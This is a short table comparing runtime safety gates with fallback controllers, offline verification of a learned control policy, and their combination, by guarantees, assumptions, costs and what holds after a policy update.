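| Property guaranteed | Any policy stays safe, and arrives only if the fallback controller can finish the task | This policy stays safe; further proofs can cover arrival or comparisons between runs | Any policy stays safe; this one also arrives or rarely needs the gate, if engineers have proved it |
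| Assumptions | The model is sound for every action the gate may pass; the state estimate, gate and fallback controller work | The model is sound wherever this policy goes, including what its sensors receive; the running network matches the verified one | The gate's assumptions for safety, and the proof's as well for everything else |
| Cost | A verified fallback mechanism, computation at every decision and some lost performance | A long analysis that may fail, and pressure to use small networks | Both sets of costs, though the proof about the policy can cover fewer conditions |
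| After a policy update | Safety still holds, but interventions may become more frequent | No guarantee until someone proves the new policy | Safety still holds, but claims about arrival and interventions need a new proof |
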